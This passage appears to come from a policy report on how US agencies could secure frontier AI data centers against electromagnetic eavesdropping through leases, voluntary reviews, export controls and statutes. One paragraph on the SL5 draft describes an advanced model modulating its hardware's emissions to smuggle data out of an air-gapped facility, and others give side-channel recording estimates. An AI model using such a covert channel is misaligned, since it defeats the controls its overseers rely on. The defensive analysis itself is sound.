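The government can also lease land to a developer. A lease covers the site regardless of what data the tenant keeps there, so a security term in the lease could apply to every data hall on the site. This avoids disputes over which machines perform a contract and which copy of the weights an agency has acquired.

In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites where companies could build frontier AI data centers. Companies leasing the sites would have had to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that protected model weights as well as buildings and equipment. The order did not require a TEMPEST review, but officials could have included one in the physical security standards.

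President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which focuses on faster construction. The new order still offers federal land but drops the earlier security conditions on model weights. Leases on military bases remain subject to "security and force protection considerations". That phrase would support, but does not require, a lease term on emanations, especially if a data center's signals or visitors could affect the base. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so the illustrative campus would be just below that threshold.

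The departments have since begun offering sites. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on about 3,100 acres across five bases. Leases on these sites could include a TEMPEST review at the design stage, when Harris and Harris think such advice is most useful. Some of the land also has guards and wide perimeters, which could increase the inspectable space.

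The military departments have broad authority to set lease terms. The main leasing statute, section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires tenants to pay fair market value for the land, in cash or in kind. It also lets the government revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary of the military department decides otherwise. A developer spending billions of dollars on a building would insist on limits to that power, and would more readily accept a fixed procedure for reviews and countermeasures than the threat of losing the site.

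Funding could work similarly. Executive Order 14318 mentions loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to purchase services as possible support for data centers. An agency could make a TEMPEST review a condition of a loan if the law governing the loan program allowed it. Agencies have less room to bargain over permits. An official deciding whether a building may affect a wetland generally has to apply the environmental statute, which gives the official no reason to ask about radio signals.

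The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a broader exchange through special compute zones. The government would help developers obtain permits and power for very large AI clusters in selected areas, and the developers would agree to stronger security. The proposal offers developers electricity and speed, which they badly want and may value more than a government contract. A TEMPEST review could easily be one of the security conditions.

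Developers can avoid the lease conditions by building elsewhere. If private land in Texas has power available next year, some will choose it over federal land that has power but comes with a long list of conditions. A lease also doesn't cover an existing campus on private land. The government might still get a review of that campus by making it a condition of offering the developer a new site, but the new site would have to be very attractive.

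### How much leverage does the government have?

Agencies have limited financial leverage over the largest developers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for a nominal $1, which suggests they valued the relationship more than the immediate income. The defense agreements are larger, but still small compared with commercial sales. If the department spent the full $200 million in Anthropic's agreement evenly over two years, the $100 million a year would equal about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

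In a dispute that same month, the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

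Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer may lose federal business rather than accept a term it strongly opposes. A TEMPEST review would probably meet less resistance, because it would protect the developer's own property and not change how anyone uses the model. The dispute might still make developers more cautious about letting government inspectors into their buildings. A company that expects to argue with an agency over one term may not want that agency to have a detailed map of its cables and power supply.

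The Department of War's supply-chain procedure lets senior officials punish a company by excluding it from certain purchases for national security systems, but it does not let them order the company to shield a building. To exclude a company, officials must first find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. Once the department stops buying from a developer, it also loses any right of access that depended on the contract.

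Competition between developers gives the government more influence. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work around the time Anthropic lost its place. If several agencies asked for the same emanations term and one major developer accepted it, the others would have to weigh refusing against losing business and looking worse than a rival. This would work best with a modest term, such as a review that doesn't automatically require countermeasures.

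A developer that wants federal customers without federal inspections can also keep the government's work away from its training campus. Anthropic's models reached users on classified defense networks through Palantir and Amazon, which provided the secure environment. If a contract required protection only for the machines doing the government's work, the CTTA would review the hosting company's building. The developer's own copy of the weights would be left out of the review, as it is with a classified enclave.

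The agency could close this gap by making the term apply to all copies of the model it uses, wherever the developer keeps them. The developer might respond by selling the agency an older or separately trained model and keeping its best model outside the agreement. An agency that wants the newest model has more bargaining power if it asks for the review while it can still choose another supplier.

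## What could a voluntary agreement achieve?

A voluntary agreement could bring all four halls of the illustrative campus under a TEMPEST review, including the halls that train commercial models. The developer owns the weights, so it can invite specialists in without anyone having to show that the weights are classified, count as CUI or fall under a government contract. No developer is publicly known to have done this. Developers have agreed to let outsiders test their models, but public accounts of those agreements do not mention emanations.

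### What developers have already agreed to

The longest-running agreements are with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The companies agreed to submit new models for review before release. Testers can often work remotely, so they have little reason under these agreements to visit a data center.

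The center is also poorly placed to inspect buildings. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the center has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. CAISSI would probably have to borrow a CTTA from another agency.

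The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is a second channel. The administration finalized it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order covers access to models but does not address emanations from the buildings that hold them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework adds any physical security provisions.

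The NSA works with industry mainly on network and software security. The October guidance on AI incidents, from CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addresses a different problem from eavesdropping. It contains ten practices for dealing with AI agents that break their operators' rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

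The most prominent voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. It describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The quoted text covers what models can do, such as helping with chemical weapons or hacking other systems, but does not mention the theft of weights, physical security or emanations.

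The signatories met administration officials again on December 3 and agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The reported milestones do not include physical security. The companies also promised in the accord to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could add a review of emanations without renegotiating the text.

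Two developers have promised more access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator working inside a developer could learn whether the developer has ever examined its emanations. But measuring them takes different training and equipment, and only a government employee can be a CTTA.

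### Which agencies could legally help?

An agency needs legal authority to spend staff time on a private building, even if the owner asks it to. NSPM-11 shows that the President wants agencies to help willing companies, but a presidential memorandum mainly directs how agencies use the powers and money Congress has already given them.

A cooperative research and development agreement would probably fit best. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and services, but not money, to a joint project with a company. The company can contribute money as well as staff and facilities. The NSA signs such agreements through its technology transfer program. The project must be research or development consistent with the laboratory's mission. Finding out how much a large AI cluster leaks would easily qualify, but repeated routine inspections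 of the same campus would look less like research.

The Defense Department can also offer its laboratories' testing services to private parties for a fee. The statute allowing this covers materials, equipment, software and "other items", so it fits a server rack better than a whole building. It also bars the department from disclosing the results outside the government without the customer's consent, a term developers would like.

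CISA is a third possibility. It gives technical assistance to private companies that ask, and its advisers already visit critical infrastructure sites to look at physical security, such as fences and access control. CISA would need to bring in a CTTA to review TEMPEST risks, and federal law generally allows one agency to pay another for such services.

### How a review of the campus could work

The developer would start by asking the agency a narrow question in writing, such as whether someone outside the fence, in a maintenance corridor or tapping the power supply could recover weights or decryption keys. It would then sign an agreement with the agency before handing over any drawings. The drawings could follow ODNI's checklist for intelligence facilities, but would also mark where the developer decrypts the weights and where it keeps the keys, because an eavesdropper would learn most there.

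The visiting team could include people from outside the NSA. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA's director both the standard-setter and the verifier for covered models. She proposes using federally funded research and development centers, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Her proposal concerns tests of models, but similar centers could measure emanations while a CTTA validates the results, which would also reduce the demand on CTTAs' time.

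Measurement should not require the developer to expose its real weights. The developer could load a dummy model with the same architecture and random weights, and give the team a copy. The team would record signals at the racks, along the cables and pipes, in the corridors and at the fence, then check whether the recordings reveal anything about the random weights. Stolen recordings would contain nothing about the real ones. The dummy model should run across as many machines as a real model, since the noise from neighboring machines is one of the main unknowns.

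Distance greatly increases the number of recordings an attacker needs. When a signal is weak compared with the noise, that number rises roughly in proportion to the loss of signal power. In open air, far enough from the source, radio power falls with the square of the distance. Horvath and colleagues needed two million recordings at one meter to narrow down a single weight. On these assumptions, a rough estimate for the same result is about 200 million recordings at ten meters and 20 billion at 100 meters.

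The real figures could be much better or worse for the developer. A larger antenna helps the attacker, while a hall full of other machines probably makes the attack harder. Signals can also fade more slowly along a power cable or metal pipe than in open air. This uncertainty is the main reason to measure an actual campus instead of relying on calculations from a single graphics card.

The CTTA would then recommend any countermeasures, as in a government review, but the developer would decide which to adopt. The developer could begin with inexpensive changes, such as filtering one power line or supervising repair workers more closely, and ask the team to repeat the measurement before considering whether to shield a hall. If the developer declines a recommendation, it should record why, so that its board knows what risk the company has accepted.

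The agreement should provide for repeat visits on a regular schedule and also when the data center installs new accelerators. New accelerators may leak differently from the ones they replace, so a review of one generation is weak evidence about the next. The developer should also be able to request a visit when researchers publish a stronger attack.

### What if the findings are classified?

The government owns the reports its specialists write, so it can classify a CTTA's findings even though it cannot classify the weights. It might have good reason to, because a report on a weak point in the campus could reveal which signals the NSA knows how to exploit or what the agency has learned about a foreign intelligence service. Some TEMPEST standards and threat data are already classified.

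The NISPOM applies to classified information that an agency releases under a cooperative research agreement. The developer would therefore need a facility clearance and cleared employees to receive a classified report, and a separate approval to store it on the campus. The agreement might give the developer the need for access that it otherwise lacks, which would allow an agency to sponsor its clearance. But the clearance process would slow an arrangement whose main attraction is speed.

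Separating the measurements from the judgment about them would be simpler. The developer could hire a private laboratory to measure its halls, and the developer would own the measurements. The CTTA could compare them with classified limits at a government site, then return an unclassified answer such as "filter this cable" or "keep visitors 20 meters from this wall".

Before the visit, the parties should settle whether the agency will provide a releasable version of its findings. Without that promise, the developer may pay for a review and learn nothing it can share with its engineers. A useful term would require the agency to approve the format of the unclassified report in advance, including how precisely it can describe a location or a countermeasure.

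### The SL5 standard as a yardstick

A public standard would let a developer do much of the work without classified documents. The closest one is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to enable frontier developers to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but the acknowledgment does not imply endorsement.

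The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, including construction. It borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the rules for SCIFs, but covers "SL5-protected information" instead of classified information. SL5-protected information includes the weights of the most capable models. The draft also adds PE-19(1), NIST's control on emanations, and names specific countermeasures, so the control would have an effect even on unclassified weights.

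| Subject | Requirement in the SL5 draft | Effect on the illustrative campus |
|---|---|---|
| Secure areas, called Red Zones | Any system with network access to protected information must be inside a continuous physical enclosure | Probably all four halls, since they train and run frontier models |
| Emanations from Red Zones | Radio-frequency shielding, dedicated power conditioning and no wireless devices | Major construction in existing halls |
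| Racks that process the most capable models | Shielding of 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, or equivalent | Most of the accelerators |
| Accreditation | The company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility | No CTTA takes part unless the developer invites one |

Shielding of 100 decibels cuts signal power by a factor of ten billion, so under the same rough assumptions, an attacker would need ten billion times as many recordings. With 40 decibels of shielding, the attacker would need 10,000 times as many, which might be enough protection for a rack far from the fence. Thiergart and colleagues list how much shielding racks need as an open question, and measurements from a working campus could help answer it.

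The task force also wants shielding available as an option for a reason unrelated to ordinary eavesdropping. An advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out of a facility with no external network connection. The draft limits how much data can leave the most sensitive systems over a network, and a radio channel would get around that limit. Even if current models wouldn't try this, the building may last for decades and house later models that might.

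The draft has a technical weakness as a benchmark for emanations. It bases the countermeasures in Red Zones on TEMPEST/1-92, the laboratory test standard that the DFARS clause also uses. Public copies of that standard are incomplete, and an equipment test standard does not cover how to shield a data hall. The draft also leaves open which TEMPEST zone classification Red Zones should have. The right classification would depend partly on the threat near each site, and private developers lack that information.

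The choice of rules from Directive 705 is flexible and depends on what the developer wants to protect. A developer worried only about theft of weights and keys would need a different subset from one that also wants to prevent sabotage or protect its research methods. Thiergart and colleagues do not give a complete list for either case. They suggest that the rules for intelligence facilities may need an updated version for AI data centers, which seems sensible because SCIF designers did not plan for halls of liquid-cooled accelerators.

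Thiergart and colleagues make their clearest call for government involvement on personnel. They doubt that private background checks can stop a capable state from placing someone inside a developer, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority to vet staff adequately. They also ask whether a company's approval of its own building provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A voluntary TEMPEST review could supply some of that assurance, because a CTTA would check the part of the building that the company's own staff are least qualified to judge.

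The SL5 draft requires shielding for any facility that adopts it, while a CTTA may conclude that distance and guards are enough. The developer could use the draft as a list of options for existing halls and as a starting point for designing new ones, and let the CTTA decide which measures are worthwhile.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run finished models. The design strictly separates systems from one another and uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND believes that companies could build these facilities with existing technology. Because they would have fixed software and limited connectivity, they would be a better fit for a national security customer than for a commercial campus that trains new models every few months.

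### What would make a promise binding?

The accord is a poor model for a binding promise. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at the committee that reviews foreign investment compares the accord with the agreements that committee negotiates. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the signatories instead say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. A later statement that the companies are committed to doing so is firmer but provides no penalty.

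A separate contract would be stronger. It could use the same kinds of terms on access, confidentiality and findings as the draft for a government customer, and require the developer to respond in writing to each recommendation. Many memoranda of understanding state that they create no legal obligations, so the parties would need to say that they intend these terms to be enforceable. Even then, a court would be more likely to award money than to order the developer to admit inspectors.

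State law may provide more pressure. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer. If a developer violates its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish frameworks when it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

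Neither law requires a TEMPEST review, but a developer could put one in its framework and so turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A promise to commission an emanations review of every site that holds frontier weights, at least every two years, would be easy to check, whereas one that offered only "appropriate physical security" would be nearly impossible to enforce. California lets developers redact details to protect their security, so the developer could publish the promise without publishing the findings.

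A developer would be bound to the review only while its framework promised one. The California law lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. So it could drop the review if the first visit went badly, though it would have to do so publicly. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

An audit could show whether the developer kept its promise. This could be one of the audits of frontier developers that Illinois law provides for, or one by the external auditors that the accord's signatories are hiring. The auditor could confirm that the visit took place, that the developer received recommendations and that the board decided what to do about each one, without needing to understand radio signals or read classified findings. This would work only if the audit's scope included the TEMPEST review, and according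 to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method.

State law could also lose its force. The White House has proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws, though it was still only a proposal in July 2026, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. A developer and an agency that want a lasting commitment should therefore put it in a contract as well as a published framework.

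### The case for and against relying on volunteers

The best argument for a voluntary review is speed, because the developer does not need a government customer and the agency does not need to write a regulation. The history of Executive Order 14409 suggests that compulsory rules would face resistance. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the signing of a nearly identical draft in May 2026 after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. A willing developer could begin talking to an agency while the argument over compulsory rules continues.

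Developers may also be more candid in a voluntary review. If they have asked for help, they have reason to point out the cable they are worried about, while fear of a penalty would encourage them to show inspectors their best hall and say little about the others. CAISI's tests offer some evidence for this. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Software is much quicker to repair than a building, but OpenAI's willingness to share access and act on the results is relevant.

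The flexibility of a voluntary agreement matters because little is known about emanations from large AI clusters. A fixed rule written today might require too much shielding, or shielding in the wrong place. The first few voluntary reviews could show which parts of a data center leak signals, and agencies could then write a better standard.

A report on the campus's weak points would be very useful to a thief, and the developer cannot control how well an agency protects it. The law on cooperative research agreements forbids the agency from releasing the company's trade secrets and allows it to withhold some jointly produced results for up to five years. These rules govern public release and do not prevent theft or leaks, so the developer should share as few drawings as the work allows and keep the most detailed ones on the campus.

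A written recommendation can also create legal risk for the developer. If the developer declines to install a recommended filter and someone later steals the weights, shareholders could use the report as evidence that the managers knew about the weakness. Some company lawyers might advise against asking for a review for this reason. It is better to get the review and record why each decision was reasonable, because ignorance of a risk that the industry discusses openly may also be a weak defense.

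Participation is likely to be uneven. The accord's signatories only partly overlap with the companies that have CAISI agreements. Microsoft agreed to testing but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not on The Decoder's list of companies with testing agreements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers have complained about the secrecy of the federal testing framework. They might also complain if agencies reserved scarce CTTAs for the largest companies.

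The developers that volunteer may be the ones that already take security most seriously. A review could still be worthwhile for any one of them, and careful terms would reduce most of the risks. The government has a harder problem if several developers hold models of similar value, because a foreign service can target one that declined.

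## Could regulation or a new statute impose a review?

Congress could pass a statute requiring a TEMPEST review of the illustrative campus, but no federal regulation currently requires one. The government has three powers that need neither a contract nor a company's consent: export controls, the Defense Production Act and the review of foreign investment. Each might support part of a review in some circumstances, but Congress designed none of them for a US company that stores its own weights in the United States.

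### The 2025 export rule on weights

The government came closest to regulating the security of private weights in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most export controls, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach.

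The rule's security conditions applied to "validated end users", companies that Commerce approves in advance to receive advanced chips for their data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security required these companies to treat weights as high-impact information under NIST's system and to have an independent assessor certify their controls every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to cooperate with the bureau's audits of their facilities, and could lose their status if they failed to comply.

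These conditions do not mention emanations. They call for controls consistent with the high baseline and add nine named controls from SP 800-53, but neither set includes PE-19. One provision requires companies to review every interface through which someone could obtain weights "directly or indirectly", and to limit how fast data can leave through it. An official might call a leaking power cable an indirect interface, but the provision sets each limit according to the interface's legitimate function, and sending out weights is not a legitimate function of a power cable.

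Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined whether Commerce should have reported these steps to Congress, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final, so the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Congress could review. The compliance date for the main security conditions, January 15, 2026, passed without enforcement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also reported in mid-2026 that Commerce had not formally rescinded the rule.

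A later administration could therefore try to enforce the existing text. It would probably have to give companies notice first, since Commerce has told them for more than a year that they need not comply.

### Why export conditions bear mainly on foreign sites

If a developer needed an export license to copy its weights to a data center in the Gulf, Commerce could make a TEMPEST review of that building a condition of the license. It could do the same for exports of chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends developing a security standard that governments could use in both purchasing and export rules. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many AI data centers outside the West, and judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against electromagnetic eavesdropping.

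The illustrative campus needs no such license. The developer buys its chips in the United States and installs them there, and customers abroad receive the model's answers but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights would not affect ordinary users of a model that runs on the developer's servers.

An export control on the weights could still affect the developer's employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. The developer might therefore need licenses for some of the engineers in its four halls, and Commerce could attach security conditions to those licenses. A condition that the developer keep unauthorized people away from the weights would fit the purpose of such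 a license, but a condition that it shield a hall from eavesdroppers outside would be harder to connect to the engineer who needed the license. The developer could also avoid the shielding condition by taking that engineer off the work.

Commerce tested the reach of these powers in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

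The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to foreign nationals in general. It also argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply has not received the model's technology. That argument is weaker for an engineer who handles the weights directly, since the essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

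Commerce first relaxed the order for selected organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

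None of those commitments concerns a building, but the episode shows how an official could obtain a review without the power to order one. A developer losing revenue every day might gladly let a CTTA in to get a control lifted. This would be a poor basis for a lasting program, because the next developer could challenge the letter in court and Commerce might lose.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President broad powers over industry for national defense, including the power to collect information. President Biden used the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to require developers of the most powerful models to report, among other things, the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting their weights. This is probably the closest the federal government has come to asking a private developer about emanations.

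Commerce then tried to make the reports routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding them to the department's existing industry surveys. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the thresholds: models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second with very fast connections between machines. Developers would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the proposal.

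Section 705 of the Act grants this power, which is wider than the survey suggests. It lets the President require reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's "premises or property". A willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The President could therefore issue a new executive order to revive the questions and ask for more detail, such as whether anyone has measured the campus's emanations, which cables leave the halls without filters, and how close visitors can get to the racks.

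Officials' authority to make the measurements themselves is less clear. They could argue that inspecting premises includes measuring the signals that leave them, and that a developer that has never taken a measurement has no useful answer to give. The developer could reply that the statute lists premises alongside books and records, which suggests examining what is already there instead of conducting a month of antenna tests. Section 705 also limits inspections to what is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, so officials would need to connect the review to the defense industrial base. They would have a good case for a model that the military uses and a weaker one for a purely commercial model.

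Even a successful inspection would only produce information, because section 705 does not authorize the government to order shielding. Another part of the Act lets the government require companies to accept priority contracts, but a supplier may reject such a contract if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its regular terms have never included admitting inspectors to its training halls.

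Most of the Act is also temporary. A 2018 law extended those provisions to September 30, 2025, and any use of them after that date depends on later extensions. If the government wants to know how exposed the industry is, the most realistic use of the Act is a compulsory questionnaire.

### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can block a foreign investment or impose conditions on it. Unlike the FOCI rules for clearances, its authority does not depend on the company doing classified work.

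CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It can also review a smaller investment in a business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investment comes with a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in certain important decisions. A fund that buys 3% of the developer and receives only financial reports would normally fall outside these rules. The definition of critical technologies draws on export control lists, so a lasting export control on weights would also make more investments in AI developers reviewable.

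If one of the illustrative developer's foreign investors has a board seat, CFIUS could negotiate a mitigation agreement. These agreements often provide for a government-approved security officer, restrictions on access to sensitive areas, outside auditors and government site visits. The Defense Department sits on the committee, so an agreement could plausibly require a CTTA to review all four halls. The penalty for breaking an agreement can reach the value of the transaction, which for a frontier developer could be billions of dollars.

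The main legal limit is that the conditions must address a national security risk arising from the investment. An investor that could obtain floor plans, send visitors or choose the supplier of power equipment could help an eavesdropper, so a review would be a sensible response. If the investor could do none of these things, a foreign service with an antenna would be equally dangerous with or without the investment, and CFIUS would struggle to justify requiring a review.

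Congress has authorized CFIUS to review foreign real estate deals that could enable eavesdropping on neighboring sites, but only near ports, military bases and other sensitive government sites. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell a cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, partly because its equipment might be capable of surveillance. A foreign buyer of the farm next to the illustrative campus would not face review under the real estate rules. Congress could extend those rules to land near designated AI data centers without requiring anything of the developer.

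### Two existing models for protecting private information

Two programs already require private companies to protect unclassified information. Safeguards Information, under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, covers the detailed security plans of nuclear power plants and other sites with nuclear material. Sensitive Security Information covers transport security, such as an airline's security program or an assessment of an airport's weak points. Both appear in the CUI Registry, but separate statutes require private holders to protect them even if they have no agreement with an agency.

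| | Safeguards Information | Sensitive Security Information |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by regulation or order | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) or the Transportation Department, mainly through listed categories |
| Who must protect it | Licensees and anyone else who obtains it | Airlines, airports, ports, their contractors and others the rules name |
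| Who may see it | People with a need to know who pass a background check, normally including an FBI criminal history check | People with a need to know; TSA can also require a background check |
| Who inspects | The commission's own inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time | TSA inspectors, who may make "any inspections or tests" at an airport |
| Penalties | Daily civil fines, with a base of $100,000 that inflation adjustments have more than tripled; prosecution for willful violations | Civil fines and orders to correct the problem |

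Congress also limited both programs. The commission must apply the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public and national security. TSA may not use its label to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. These limits would matter for AI because a developer might want to call an embarrassing safety failure a security secret.

The nuclear and transport programs are imperfect models for protecting weights, because they mainly protect information about security, while weights are what a thief wants to steal. The nuclear equivalent of weights is uranium, which the commission protects through separate rules on guards, barriers and alarms. It also tests plants with mock attacks at least every three years. A statute for AI would therefore need one part requiring developers to keep weights from leaking through emanations, and another protecting the findings of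 each review. The two programs are good models for the second part. The closest parallel for the first is the mock attack, because a TEMPEST measurement is a controlled attempt to steal data.

### What a statute for AI facilities could say

The duty should apply where unusually valuable weights are present in readable form. Congress could impose it on any US facility that stores or runs the unencrypted weights of a covered frontier model, a designation made by the NSA's director under Executive Order 14409. A facility with only encrypted backups would be exempt unless it also held the keys. Published weights would also be exempt, as they were under the 2025 export rule. A developer should be able to contest the designation, because the director now chooses models for their cyber capabilities, and a statute would make that choice the basis for requiring buildings to be secured.

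Commerce or Homeland Security could run the program, borrowing CTTAs from the NSA or another agency. Civilian leadership would answer the objection Congress raised in the 1980s. Accredited private laboratories could take the measurements, much as the 2025 export rule relied on private assessors.

Congress could direct the agency to set a standard that specifies what an attacker must be unable to recover and from where, and let the developer choose how to meet it. Under the former federal program for chemical plants, the Department of Homeland Security could reject a plant's security plan as inadequate, but not just because it lacked a particular measure. The same rule for AI would let one developer rely on a wide fenced perimeter and another on shielded racks. Such a program can be fragile, however. Congress let the chemical program's authority expire in July 2023.

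The statute could follow the transport model and place findings in a new category of protected information, which the developer's engineers may read if they need it. The developer should receive a usable unclassified version, as in a voluntary agreement. The statute should also exempt findings from public records requests, bar the agency from using its recordings for any other purpose, and protect employees who report a hidden weakness to Congress or an inspector general.

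The remedy should depend on what the CTTA finds. If the review finds no practical way to recover useful data, the statute should require nothing more until the hardware or the building changes. If it finds one, the developer could have 60 days to propose a solution, and the agency could order one if the proposal is inadequate. An order should meet the cost-effectiveness test that CTTAs already use for government buildings, and the developer should be able to appeal it. Daily fines would be appropriate if the developer refuses to admit the team or carry out a final order, but a power to shut down a campus because of an unfiltered cable would be excessive.

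A statute would also need to say who pays. Nuclear licensees pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget, including charges for inspectors' time. Congress could do the same here and have developers pay for countermeasures too, since they own the weights. Public funding would be reasonable if the agency demands protection against a foreign state well beyond what the company would buy for its own business. A workable compromise is for the government to pay for the first round of reviews, from which the government would learn how much AI hardware leaks, and for developers to pay for later ones.

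### What Congress has considered

No bill from 2025 or 2026 whose contents are widely reported would require a TEMPEST review. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act comes closest in subject. Representative Darin LaHood introduced the House version, H.R. 3919, on June 11, 2025, with one other Republican and two Democrats. U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) records its referral to the House Intelligence Committee, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) still listed that referral as the latest action in mid-June 2026. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Senate version, S. 3202, on November 19, 2025. Congress had not enacted it by February 2026, according to AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025).

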